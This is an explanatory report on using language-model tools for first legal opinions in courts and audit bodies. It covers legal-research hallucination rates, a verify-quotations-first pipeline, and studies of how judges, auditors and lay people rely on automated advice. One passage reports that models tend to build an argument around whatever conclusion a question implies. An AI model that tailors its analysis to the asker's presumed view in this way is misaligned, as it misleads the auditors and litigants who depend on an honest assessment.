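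A search can return outdated law if its index ignores dates. Koenecke and colleagues stress that a legal database needs to record each ruling's date, jurisdiction and relation to later rulings. In the Thai study, a search of current law found 40% of the sections the court had relied on. Limiting the search to the law in force on the date of the decision raised this to only 48%.

A model can misdescribe what it finds even if the search is perfect. For example, it may present a party's argument as the court's decision. Paid databases don't remove this risk. Demir mentions a US federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote the filings admitted relying on legal propositions from Westlaw's AI without checking them.

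Some models also barely use the search tools they are given. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 33 models a tool for searching Thai law. Twenty-seven improved, by up to 2.6 points on a ten-point scale, but six got slightly worse, and four of those six never called the tool. A court that buys a system with retrieval should check the logs to see whether the model searches.

### Quotations first, recommendation last

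The Default Assistant, Stanford's tool for checking debt cases in Los Angeles, prevents one kind of error by the order in which it works. In the version that Worledge and colleagues first described, it goes through these steps for each part of a legal requirement:

1. A search retrieves the pages of the case file that seem relevant.
2. The language model, GPT-4.1, extracts the quotations and tables needed to judge the requirement.
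3. A program looks for each of them in the original file. It ignores differences in spacing and tolerates small deviations in quotations, and it finds tables by the values in them.
4. The program replaces the model's version of each passage with text copied directly from the file. It discards anything it can't find.
5. The model receives only the surviving passages and writes a recommendation, "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with an explanation that cites them.

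The reviewer can open the original page next to the explanation, with the passage highlighted where possible. The conclusion comes last because a model that writes it first can then look for a quotation just to make it appear supported. Step 4 should exclude an invented bank statement.

The method would suit Aurora's allegation that its reply was ignored well. The model would extract the time from the upload receipt and the hospital's statement in its decision that no reply existed. The program would find both, and the recommendation would be based on them. For the allegation of a false certificate, the program could find only Aurora's own accusation. A well-designed tool would then report that the file contains no other evidence.

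The procedure verifies the evidence in the file but not the interpretation of the law. Lawyers and court staff wrote the list of requirements in advance, so the Default Assistant doesn't have to determine what the statute means or whether a precedent is still valid. A court could apply the same steps to a library of statutes and rulings, but that would cover only the first two of the six checks. The steps would not detect the misleading use of Ruling A and would add a highlighted quotation beside it.

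Even for facts, a verified quotation proves only that the document contains those words. If Boreal's certificate is a forgery, the program will still find its text in the file. A genuine passage on page 12 may contradict one on page 40 that the search missed. If a bad scan makes a real passage unreadable, the program may discard good evidence. In a debt case, discarding it leads to an unnecessary flag, which a reviewer can clear up. At the TCU, it could count against the complainant.

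The tool's results confirm that accurate quotations don't guarantee a correct conclusion. Working alone, the Default Assistant judged the date of the last payment and the four-year time limit correctly in 86% of reviews, compared with 98% for the sworn declaration. Checking the time limit requires finding a date, confirming it in a sworn document and doing arithmetic, while checking the declaration mostly requires finding one signed by a suitable person.

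### How often legal research tools are wrong

A 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford found that commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. Some vendors had marketed these tools as free of hallucinations. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, general-purpose models without a legal database hallucinated at least 58% of the time. Hallucinations here include answers that cite a real source for something it doesn't support, as well as invented cases. The products tested have since changed.

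*VLAIR*, an October 2025 study by the testing company Vals AI, compared three legal AI products and ChatGPT with lawyers who didn't use generative AI on 200 questions from US law firms. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing who had written them. The legal products' answers were accurate 78% to 81% of the time, and ChatGPT's 80%. On the overall score, which also counted sources and presentation, the four products got 74% to 78% and the lawyers got 69%.

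The tools scored higher than the lawyers. The lawyers wrote shorter answers, which may have lowered their marks for completeness, but fewer of their answers scored zero. The legal products scored about 6 points higher than ChatGPT for citing relevant and valid sources. Most participants struggled when a question involved more than one jurisdiction, though only 14 questions did. According to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*, none of the market leaders took part, so the study can't show whether the products Magesh and colleagues criticised have improved.

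Results are much less reassuring on a stricter test, *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Practising lawyers wrote 413 research questions and listed everything a correct answer must contain, about nine items on average. An answer passed only if it contained every item and its sources checked out. The best of 13 models, Claude Opus 4.8, passed on 42.9% of questions, although it earned 85% of the available marks. Without search tools, it passed on 8.7%.

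Missing one item out of nine is often not a failure in a first opinion that an auditor will develop further. But on 29.5% of questions, averaged across the models, the answer missed at least one of the items the lawyers considered most important, such as the central legal conclusion. Another 4.3% of answers contained everything required and failed only because a link was broken or didn't lead to the claimed authority. Checking links would catch those failures, but not the missing items. Models also did worse on questions that required reconciling several or conflicting authorities, as the low-bid allegation does, passing 20.4% of them compared with 29.9% of the others.

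Newer models perform better. On 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led the leaderboard of Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026) with 55.77%, and three other models scored 55.29%. The benchmark has 208 test questions, so the gap appears to be a single question (116 correct answers versus 115).

The best models now rarely invent citations. When models answered from memory in the Thai study, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none, while Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a small open-weight model, invented 53% of the sections it cited. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models. The share of invented or mismatched case citations fell from about 25% in the GPT-3.5 models to 1.2% in mid-2024, but rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Later models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

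Even with the correct sources, a model can still reach a different verdict from the court. When Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave the commercial models exactly the sections the Thai court had relied on, in the right version, the models reached the court's verdict in 72% to 92% of answers.

### When the court's own order fails the checks

Demir notes that the public tracker includes orders written by judges. In June 2025, Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. He withdrew his opinion after the company's lawyers pointed out that it misreported the outcomes of real cases and quoted sentences that those cases didn't contain. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley that October, he explained that a law-school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the rules of his chambers. Because the cited cases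 existed, someone had to read them to find the errors.

In July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate of the federal court in southern Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. This order is the closer parallel to a preliminary merit assessment, because a judge who grants such relief has to consider whether the claim is likely to succeed. The state's lawyers found that the order named people who weren't parties, quoted words that weren't in the law, and relied on statements that weren't in the file. Wingate replaced the order and told Grassley that a law clerk had used the AI search service Perplexity to compile material from the case record. Searching the file and the statute for each quotation, as the Default Assistant does with case files, would probably have caught many of these errors.

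Both judges wrote that the drafts were published without their chambers' usual review, which in Wingate's chambers included cite-checking software. Nothing prevented a clerk or a court office from publishing an unchecked draft.

The Georgia Court of Appeals dealt with a different failure in *Shahid v. Esaam*, also in June 2025. A trial judge had refused to reopen a divorce case in an order that relied on two cases that don't exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently prepared the order. The judge saw the draft before signing it, but evidently nobody at the trial court looked up the two cases. The appeal court set the order aside and fined the lawyer $2,500.

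In all three disputes, the losing side exposed the errors. That protection is weak at the stage when courts want a first opinion. A complainant has little reason to question a citation in its favour, the agency may not have been heard yet, and in Los Angeles few debt defendants respond.

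## Does a first opinion from a machine sway judges and auditors?

When no opposing party is there to catch a mistake in the draft, the person reading it has to catch it. Suppose a model calls Aurora's false-certificate allegation well founded, and the auditor copies the paragraph into the instruction. The finished instruction looks the same whether the draft changed her mind, which would count as influence, or she would have believed Aurora anyway.

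### Why an auditor might accept a wrong opinion

One explanation is anchoring, in which the auditor starts from "well founded" and doesn't move far enough away from it. This could happen even if she reads every page of the file.

An auditor who is given a language model's finished paragraph may also stop looking too early, assuming that the work is done. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military. They attributed over-reliance to limits on attention, and found that people were especially likely to skip their own checks under a heavy mental load.

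The way the auditor asks can make this worse. A judge's commentary, *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, warns that language models tend to build an argument around whatever conclusion the question implies. If she asks why the certificate is false, she will probably get reasons, when she needed to hear that the file has no evidence either way.

Readers may also mistake good prose for good legal work. In *Invisible Judgments*, Dominguez Braswell (2026), a US magistrate judge, worries that polished writing hides the many small choices behind a ruling, such as which facts come first and which precedent seems closest. A law clerk's memo already hides some of these choices from the judge, but an AI system makes them all in seconds and presents only the result. Dominguez Braswell considers these hidden choices far more dangerous than hallucinations. The essay has no data to support that ranking,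 and data would be hard to get because researchers can't count misleading emphases the way they count invented cases.

Evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automated advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites one experiment in which people relied on it more when time was short and another in which they relied on it less.

Finally, agreeing with the tool may be safer. An auditor who makes a mistake by following the court's own tool can blame the tool, while one who wrongly overrides it has no such excuse. Prison officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to rate the risk that inmates will reoffend. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) write in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* that an official needs a second person's approval to change a rating, and they cite a report that officials disagree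 with the system only 3.2% of the time. The extra approval may be one reason, but officials may also have found most ratings reasonable after thinking about them.

These explanations predict different things, so experiments could tell them apart:

| Explanation | Change in the experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Pick the opinion at random and tell auditors so | It still shifts their answers |
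| Skipped search | Record which documents auditors open | Auditors with an opinion open fewer, and miss more |
| Fluency | Put the same opinion in clumsy prose | Auditors accept it less often |
| Time pressure | Double the time available | Auditors accept fewer wrong opinions |
| Safety of agreeing | Collect some answers anonymously | Auditors agree with the tool more when they have to sign |

More than one can be true at once. An auditor who is short of time will probably also search less.

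John and colleagues surveyed 380 Indian law students about how often they check citations supplied by AI. Students who had come across several invented citations rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had come across none. Finding invented citations may lead students to check more, or students who check more may find more of them; the survey data don't show which. If finding invented citations does lead people to check, they will check less as models improve and invent fewer.

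### Wrong flags and missing flags

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of mistakes people make with automated aids. A commission error is acting on wrong output, as the auditor does when she copies the paragraph about the certificate. An omission error is missing a problem because the system didn't flag it. If the model's output omits Aurora's ignored reply, the auditor may overlook it.

Omission errors are harder to study because researchers have to plant a defect that the tool doesn't mention, then compare how often people find it with and without the tool. The experiments described below mostly tested wrong advice, so they provide little evidence about omissions, which is a serious gap when the tool is giving a first opinion on a complaint.

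### Two ways to measure reliance

The weight of advice measures how far a person moves towards an adviser's answer:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Suppose the auditor puts the chance that the TCU will uphold the low-bid allegation at 40%. The tool's estimate is 80%, and she revises hers to 60%. The weight of advice is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.5. It would be 0 if she had kept her own estimate and 1 if she had adopted the tool's.

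Advice deserves about half the weight when it is independent of a person's own estimate and equally reliable, but people usually give it less. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average, though general practitioners who got AI estimates of cancer risk moved about 54% of the way. When people discount advice because it comes from a machine, researchers call it algorithm aversion.

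The measure has some gaps. If the auditor's first estimate already matches the tool's 80%, the formula divides by zero, even though the tool's agreement may well make her surer and stop her from checking. Some researchers use absolute values, so an auditor who moves from 40% down to 20% also scores 0.5, despite moving away from the advice. More importantly, the weight of advice doesn't reflect whether the advice was right, so a weight of 1 could be ideal or terrible.

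The over-reliance rate deals with that last problem because it counts only the wrong opinions. Take a tool that is right 90% of the time, and auditors who accept 95% of its right opinions and 60% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 yes-or-no opinions:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 900 right opinions | 855 | 45 |
| 100 wrong opinions | 60 | 40 |

The auditors are right 855 + 40 = 895 times out of 1,000, or 89.5%. If they would have been right 80% of the time on their own, using the tool has cut their mistakes from 200 to 105. In that case, a court could truthfully report both that the tool improves decisions and that the auditors miss most of its errors (60 out of 100).

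The auditors also did slightly worse than the tool alone, which was right 900 times, because they rejected 45 right opinions and only 40 wrong ones. Their review may still have been useful if the 40 mistakes they caught were more expensive than the 45 they introduced.

The over-reliance rate, however, doesn't measure influence. If the auditors would have got 20 of those 100 cases wrong on their own, the tool added 40 mistakes. But the cases that are hard for a model may be hard for people too. If the auditors would have got 50 wrong on their own, the tool added only ten. The over-reliance rate is 60% either way. To separate influence from shared error, researchers need to know what people would have decided without the tool.

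### Wrong advice about guilt

Agudo and colleagues came close to testing the effect of a wrong first opinion. They recruited 150 people in Spain, few with any legal background, and gave each three criminal cases with seven witness statements. Participants rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI system also gave a rating, which matched the evidence in the first two cases and contradicted it in the last. Half of the participants saw the AI's rating before giving their own, and half saw it afterwards.

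In the last case, 66% of the people who judged first got the answer right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the wrong rating. But only 25 of the 150 participants (17%) accepted the wrong rating when they saw it.

Both can be true because people could also choose "medium". When the screen showed the wrong rating, 25 people adopted it and 58 gave the right answer, so the other 67 must have chosen "medium". Some of them would have done so anyway, since a third of the people who judged first got the case wrong without help. Still, the over-reliance rate of 17% leaves out much of the damage. An auditor who reads that the ignored-reply allegation is unfounded may not agree, because the upload receipt is in the file. But she may write "inconclusive" instead, which weakens a good allegation even though she didn't accept the machine's opinion.

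Judging first gave less protection than the 66% suggests. When those participants then saw the wrong rating and had to confirm or change it, only 43% gave the right answer. This was not significantly better than the 34% in the other group at the same step.

In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers from several countries rated guilt in nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100. The evidence was clearer than in the first experiment, and the AI was wrong in three cases. When the evidence pointed to innocence, people who had seen a wrong rating put guilt at 28 on average, against 18 for people who hadn't seen it yet. When the evidence pointed to guilt, those who had seen it averaged 71, against 80 for those who hadn't. Both differences were about half a standard deviation.

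Right ratings helped by only 2 to 3.5 points, and neither difference was statistically significant. There may have been little room for improvement, because the evidence already made the answer obvious. At face value, each right rating added about 2.75 points and each wrong one subtracted about 9.5, so a tool would have to be right about 78% of the time to break even. The tool in the experiment was right 67% of the time. The break-even figure is very rough, and if right ratings don't help at all on easy cases, only a perfect tool would break even. A tool might help much more on hard cases, which the experiment deliberately excluded.

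### Machine advice against human advice

In *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms*, Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,019 Americans with experience in law or policing to test whether a machine's opinion influenced them more than a person's. The survey ran in October and November 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Lawyers and law students made up 42% of the sample, and judges made up less than 3%, or about 29 people.

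In the first of three experiments, participants estimated how likely a defendant was to commit another felony within two years. They then saw a second estimate and could revise their own. The second estimate was the same whether the researchers attributed it to an algorithm, a judge with more than ten years of experience, or a survey of people like the participant.

Most participants stuck fairly closely to their own view, and 79% gave the advice less than half weight. They gave the algorithm about 6% more weight than the judge, and the judge about 12% more than the survey. The practical difference between algorithm and judge was tiny. Final estimates were only about one point closer to the algorithm's advice, which could be due to chance.

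Participants' stated opinions of algorithms were a poor predictor of how much they relied on the algorithm's advice. One wrote that "Algorithms aren't super reliable for human behaviors" and then changed their forecasts to match the algorithm's exactly. Another called algorithms good but gave the advice no weight. A court that asks its auditors whether they trust the tool will therefore learn little about whether they rely on it.

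The ranking also depended on the task. In a sentencing scenario, participants stayed closer to a recommended two-year sentence when it came from a prosecutor or probation officer than from a judge or an algorithm. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that a prosecutor who asks for leniency is unusually convincing because prosecutors normally want the opposite. By the same logic, an auditor might take a machine's opinion more seriously when it goes against the complaint the machine was summarising, though the experiment did not test this.

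These findings make it less likely that legal professionals either accept machine advice without question or reject it outright. They don't show over-reliance, because the researchers didn't score the advice as right or wrong.

Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, studied how people choose a sentence when a judge and an AI disagree. Japanese adults read about a killing and imagined deciding the sentence alongside professional judges, as lay judges do in Japan. Half were told that the judge recommended prison and the AI a suspended sentence, and the other half the reverse. Participants gave their own choice on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

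Swapping the two recommendations made no significant difference in either experiment. Mitigating circumstances, such as years of domestic violence by the victim, lowered the average answer from 5.2 to 3.4 in the first experiment and from 6.0 to 3.6 in the second.

Watamura and colleagues conclude that people deferred to the judge and the AI equally. But every participant saw two opposite recommendations, and there was no comparison group that saw none, so the results can't show whether the recommendations influenced people equally and cancelled out or had no influence at all. If they cancelled out, that would be good news for a court of accounts, because an auditor's contrary view could neutralise a machine's wrong one before the minister decides. About half of the original participants also failed a simple check on whether they had read the case, which left 787 people in the first experiment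 and 860 in the second.

### Auditors and other experts

In the best-known experiment on auditors, *Man Versus Machine* (2022), Commerford, Dennis and colleagues gave auditors evidence that contradicted a client's estimate of a complex item in its accounts. They told some auditors that the evidence came from their firm's AI system and others that it came from a human specialist. Auditors gave the AI's evidence less weight and proposed smaller corrections, particularly when the client had based its estimate on relatively objective inputs.

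At the TCU, this would mean an auditor playing down a tool's correct warning of an irregularity. A study of over-reliance alone would not detect that mistake. But Commerford and colleagues tested financial auditors, who check company accounts, and the machine's evidence was about the value of an item. An auditor at a court of accounts is in a rather different position when reading three well-argued paragraphs about article 59.

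Judges seem sceptical of machines too, at least of those that give scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk scores in criminal courts. They found that judges often overrode the scores, and they found no sign of over-reliance.

Doctors are a useful comparison because they are experts and their answers can be checked. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimate shown. In both sessions, the experts worked under time pressure on half of the images.

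The AI made the experts more accurate overall, but they also changed right estimates to wrong ones after wrong AI advice, at a rate of about 7%. This figure isn't comparable to the 60% in the example above, because it leaves out mistakes that the expert and the AI would have made independently. Some of the reversals may also be ordinary inconsistency. Nobody re-estimated the images without the AI, so it is unclear how often experts would have made such reversals after two weeks anyway.

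In their final estimates, experts gave the AI's number almost as much weight as their own first estimate. Time pressure didn't make the harmful reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger and led experts to give the AI's number more weight. This is discouraging for a research attorney with four minutes per file, though the result comes from one small study of a visual task.

Experts relied on the AI less if they had more experience or had been confident in their unaided estimates, but more if they felt confident while using it. An auditor's confidence in a conclusion she reached with an AI draft in front of her may therefore come from the draft, and a supervisor shouldn't take it as proof that she thought independently.

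### Judges and earlier opinions

Long before language models existed, researchers showed that numbers can anchor judges. Dominguez Braswell mentions a study of 167 federal magistrate judges in which anchoring, framing and other biases affected decisions, and a later study in which irrelevant numbers skewed damages and sentences. These results make it hard to argue that legal training protects against anchoring. But they involve numbers, and the merits of a claim usually depend on reasons.

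Warmuth's doctoral thesis on German appeals, *Die Entscheidungsfindung von Richtern*, tests the influence of something closer to a merits opinion, the first court's decision. Warmuth gave 136 appeal judges the same two civil cases, but told one group that the claimant had won and another that the claim had largely failed. In one of the two cases, both groups tended to uphold the decision they had read about.

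The evidence is weaker than it seems, because the effect appeared in only one case and the conclusion rests on finding no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.50). A noisy measurement can produce the same result. Appeal judges also have a good reason to lean towards the first decision, since German law largely binds them to the first court's findings of fact. Warmuth argues that this legitimate deference makes irrational deference more likely.

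A machine's first opinion has no such legal authority, so a judge might find INACIA's opinion on Aurora's complaint easier to set aside than a colleague's ruling. But the colleague's ruling might be easier to set aside if the judge knew that the machine had read the entire file and the colleague had only skimmed it.

### From a score to a written opinion

Nearly all of these experiments lack a written legal opinion. Searches found no study that gave sitting judges a wrong opinion from a language model, though one may exist. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest trial of a language model with judges, which covered 1,559 judges in Pakistan. Its main findings concern how many cases courts resolved, how often parties appealed and how well judges wrote.

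Filling the gap with results from lay people is risky. Agudo and colleagues justify their choice of participants with earlier research that found no difference between lay people and professionals. But Posner and Saran noted that in the war crimes appeal, the defendant's character swayed judges and not law students. If judges and law students can differ that much on the same case, so can judges and people recruited online. Judges could be harder to sway than lay people because they are more likely to notice that an opinion misstates the law, or easier to sway because they are more likely to have many other cases waiting.

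Wrong advice could be easier to catch when it comes with written reasons than when it is a bare rating such as "high probability of guilt", because an auditor can check the reasons. If the model says that the issuer never gave Boreal a certificate, for example, she can look for a document that supports this and find that there isn't one. But written reasons could also make wrong advice more persuasive. Bare ratings shifted lay people by 10 points on cases with an obvious answer, and a fluent argument on a hard case might shift them further.

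Experiments are also short. Participants in the studies by Agudo and colleagues saw the AI make a mistake in one case out of three, often enough to make people suspicious. An auditor whose tool is wrong once in 20 opinions might go weeks without noticing an error and check less and less.

Agudo and colleagues contrast the low acceptance rate in their experiments (17%) with the 96.8% rate at which officials in Catalonia agree with RisCanvi. However, the 17% is the share of wrong ratings that people accepted, while the 96.8% is a share of all ratings, right and wrong. These two measures also differed in the auditor example, where overall acceptance was 91.5% and the over-reliance rate was 60%.

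High agreement with a tool limits how many of its errors human reviewers can catch. Suppose a tool is wrong in 100 of 1,000 opinions and auditors reject 3.2% of the 1,000, or 32. Even if every rejection was justified, the auditors accepted 68 wrong opinions.

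## Do people decide better with an AI assessment in front of them?

Researchers have to compare people who have a tool with people who don't to find out whether it prevents more mistakes than it causes. The comparison closest to a preliminary merit assessment comes from the Los Angeles debt cases.

### The audit behind the trial

Worledge and colleagues had three law students check each of 200 case files against the legal requirements, and scored people against the answer that at least two of the students gave. They didn't use the court's own decisions as the correct answers, because they suspected that hurried staff had missed things.

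Of these cases, 100 were a random sample of those in which the court had granted default judgment. The students found that 37 of them needed an amended filing first, four should have ended in a smaller award, and four should have failed, for example because the debt was too old. (The later audit of 188 judgments gave similar rates, except that more of them needed a smaller award.) The other 100 cases were a random sample of requests for default judgment. Six had defects that should have ruled out judgment, but the court had rejected none of the 100 on the grounds the students checked.

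The students disagreed most about the date of the last payment and the four-year time limit, where their answers matched 85% of the time. Some of the "mistakes" people later made on this requirement may therefore be reasonable disagreements with the majority.

### Faster, and mostly less strict

For the trial, 66 law students took an 80-minute course designed with one of the court's research attorneys, then reviewed cases, with up to ten minutes for each case. Worledge and colleagues randomly divided the students into two groups. Both had the case file and a checklist of seven requirements. One group also saw the Default Assistant's recommendation on each requirement, with quotations that a program had verified against the file.

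The students with the tool were right 93.2% of the time, compared with 88.3% for the others, which means they made about two-fifths fewer errors. They were also 25.9% faster, saving about a minute and a half per case. Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

However, a student who approved everything without reading it would have been right 93.1% of the time. Each group made 1,519 individual judgments, and only 105 of them concerned a requirement that the case failed to meet. So it matters a great deal which errors the tool removed. The published rates are detailed enough to work out the counts:

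| Requirement | Defects | Found without tool | Found with tool | False alarms without tool | False alarms with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment and time limit | 35 | 32 | 34 | 44 | 24 |
| Debtor's address | 24 | 18 | 16 | 25 | 11 |
| Request matches complaint | 19 | 11 | 18 | 14 | 20 |
| Balance of the debt | 17 | 14 | 13 | 27 | 10 |
| Chain of ownership | 9 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 13 |
| Agreement to the debt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
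| Sworn declaration | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 3 |

The students with the tool made 75 fewer errors. Of those, 69 were false alarms and only six were missed defects.

The tool most clearly improved detection of requests that asked for more than the complaint did. Students caught 95% of these with the tool and 58% without it. They also raised more false alarms with the tool, so their accuracy on this requirement was about 90% either way. Detection fell slightly for the debtor's address and the balance of the debt, by two cases and one case respectively, which could easily be chance. Excluding the requests that went beyond the complaint, students found 70 defects without the tool and 69 with it.

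The tool in this trial mainly protected debt buyers from the false alarms of overly strict students. The court hardly ever rejects a request, so its problem is missed defects, which hurt defendants. Worledge and colleagues think the tool might improve detection more in court than in the trial, because their students already rejected so many cases without it. That is plausible, but it depends on whether staff who are used to approving requests would act on the tool's flags.

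### What the trial leaves open

When a student ran out of time, the website recorded every unfinished item as "Satisfied". That answer is correct about 93% of the time, so the rule inflates slow reviewers' overall accuracy but counts any defects in their unfinished items as missed. If students without the tool left more items unfinished, the trial would understate the tool's effect on accuracy and overstate its effect on defect detection. Worledge and colleagues don't report how many items each group left unfinished.

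The published figures also don't show separately what students did when the tool was wrong. The tool alone would have made about 112 errors on the same cases, compared with 103 for the students who used it. The students may have corrected many of its errors and added some of their own, or they may have copied most of its errors and added very few. The published figures are compatible with an over-reliance rate anywhere from zero to about 85%.

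Worledge and colleagues note that students with the tool often did better than the tool alone, and take this as a sign that the students didn't rely on it entirely. On the time limit, for example, the students were right 88% of the time and the tool 86%. The students did worse than the tool on only one requirement, whether the request matched the complaint. These results rule out pure copying, but they reveal little about how carefully the students checked the tool's answers.

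The session lasted four hours, including the training, so students had little time to get used to a tool that was nearly always right. Court staff would have months to get used to it, but they also have much more experience with these files and might spot a bad recommendation sooner. The team planned a year-long study at the court before any permanent use.

Worledge and colleagues suspect that the unaided students benefited from the checklist and from having ten minutes instead of about four. The court has no standard checklist of this kind, but it could adopt one without using AI.

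The researchers also tested the tool for bias by replacing the defendants' names with names typical of different racial groups and of men and women. Its accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. The test covered only the tool, so it doesn't show whether reviewers treat its recommendations differently depending on the defendant's name.

For a court of accounts, the results are most relevant to allegations that depend on finding something in the file. The tool might well help an auditor find Aurora's upload receipt. The trial included nothing like the low-bid allegation, where the facts are clear but the law is uncertain.

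### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

Mehmood and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with sitting judges. They worked with Pakistan's Federal Judicial Academy to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. To answer a question, it retrieves passages from about 129,000 rulings and statutes (retrieval-augmented generation) and cites those passages in footnotes that the judge can open.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges, about half the country's total, to one of three groups:

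- 1,197 judges got JudgeGPT and six evening lectures on how to use it, including how to check its answers.
- 180 judges got JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology.
- 182 judges got only the general course.

Targeted training greatly increased judges' use of the tool. Judges who had the targeted lectures sent about 212 prompts on average, compared with about 25 for those who had only the general course.

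Districts where more judges had received the tool and the lectures also resolved more cases. In the median district, where a fifth of the judges had received them, courts resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3% more than average. Judges didn't report working longer hours. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that each dollar spent on JudgeGPT saved $38.50, based on what it would cost to hire enough judges to do the same work. That calculation, like the TCU's, leaves out the cost of wrong decisions.

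The 6.3% is less solid than a randomised trial of 1,559 judges would suggest, because it comes from comparing districts rather than the trial's three groups. The court statistics end in December 2024, and the two smaller groups didn't start until February 2025. The researchers therefore compared districts where many judges were in the first wave of training, which began in March 2024, with districts where few were. The trial randomised which volunteers went first, but not how many judges volunteered in each district, so districts with keen judges may have been improving anyway. The researchers found little sign of this in earlier years. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the lectures.

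The effect is also surprisingly large. If a fifth of the judges raised a district's output by 6.3%, each of them must have resolved about 32% more cases. An average district has about 20 judges, so four trained judges would account for 1,848 extra cases, or roughly 460 each. By the end of 2024, trained judges had sent only a little over 200 prompts each, which would mean more than two extra cases per prompt. The lectures may have changed how they worked more generally, or other differences between districts may explain part of the gain.

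The paper's summary table gives a maximum of 48 for the share of trained judges in a district, but a share can't exceed 1. Either the table is mislabelled or something is wrong with the variable behind the main result. The researchers also didn't include case resolution among the primary outcomes they registered in advance, though they had named shorter backlogs as an aim of the project.

### Few judges asked it who should win

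Mehmood and colleagues had a model sort judges' JudgeGPT chat logs by purpose. For the average judge, about 40% of conversations were open legal questions, such as whether a plaintiff has to appear in person. Another 17% were requests to improve a text, 15% to write a new one, and 12% to find statutes or cases.

Only about 8% asked what the ruling should be in a particular case, which is the use closest to a preliminary merit assessment. One judge, for example, described two brothers fighting over their late father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" A minority of judges asked most of these questions, since the share was below 1% for half of the judges.

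A broader category, requests that left the outcome, the reasoning or the drafting largely to the model, made up about 18% of the average judge's conversations. A judge who asks for a complete order based on a few facts also gets a decision on the merits, even without asking for one.

The targeted lectures shifted use towards improving and summarising texts and away from open legal questions, which the lecturers had warned were especially likely to produce hallucinations. This is some reason to think that training can steer judges towards safer uses. But if the gains came from editing and summarising, we can learn little from them about what happens when a judge reads a machine's opinion on who should win.

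The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* argues that JudgeGPT's gains are probably a minimum, because it ran on models that are now old and newer ones write better and hallucinate less. That may be true of speed, but it is less clear for the quality of decisions, because judges might check a better model's output less.

### Why appeals can't show whether the decisions were right

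Mehmood and colleagues looked for signs that faster decisions were worse and found no rise in appeals. Courts in the sample received about 19 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases, and the rate was slightly lower where more judges had the tool and the training.

The appeal rate offers some reassurance that judges aren't rushing cases so badly that losing parties appeal in large numbers, but it is weak evidence about whether judges get the law right. A litigant has to notice the error, be able to afford an appeal and think it worth the trouble. Someone who loses because the judge relied on a plausible but mistaken statement of law may never find out. If people appeal wrong decisions no more often than right ones, the appeal rate won't change however many errors judges make.

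Even if litigants appeal wrong decisions more often than right ones, a tool that causes more wrong decisions can barely change the appeal rate. Suppose that litigants appeal 10% of wrong decisions and 2% of right ones, and that the tool leads judges to wrongly decide 10 more cases per 1,000. Appeals from those judges' decisions would rise by 0.8 per 1,000. If a fifth of the judges in the district have the tool, the district's rate would rise by 0.16 per 1,000, from about 19.4 to 19.5.

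The number of appeals per resolved case can also fall for a while when courts speed up, even if judges decide cases the same way as before. A case resolved in December counts immediately, but the appeal may not arrive until the following year.

Reversals on appeal would be more informative, because a second judge has looked at the decision and found it wrong. Mehmood and colleagues couldn't use them yet, since appeals in Pakistan can take years. Reversals would still leave out cases nobody appealed.

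### Why good writing can't show it either

The researchers also had GPT-5-mini compare each judge's opinions from before and after the experiment. It picked the later opinion as better about 59% of the time for judges with the tool and the targeted training, and 42% of the time for judges without the tool. This evidence is weak because it comes from only 259 judges, and under a more cautious statistical test the results were consistent with the tool having no effect.

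To check GPT-5-mini's judgments, two Pakistani lawyers compared 90 pairs of opinions. Excluding ties, they agreed with the model about 71% of the time and with each other 73% of the time. So the model predicted a lawyer's preference about as well as another lawyer would. This agreement doesn't show that the model or the lawyers could tell whether an opinion was correct.

A grader who compares two opinions on different cases without seeing the files can judge whether each is clear and well organised, but not whether the judge left out a document or got a date wrong. Such a grader could easily give a higher mark to an elegant opinion explaining why Boreal's forged certificate invalidates the tender than to a clumsy one noting that nobody has produced any evidence of forgery.

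The way the researchers obtained the opinions adds to the uncertainty. Pakistan doesn't systematically digitise trial court judgments, so the judges submitted opinions themselves as part of their course, and they may have chosen their best. The later opinions by judges with JudgeGPT also contained more text that a detection program classified as AI-written, and a model may favour prose that resembles its own.

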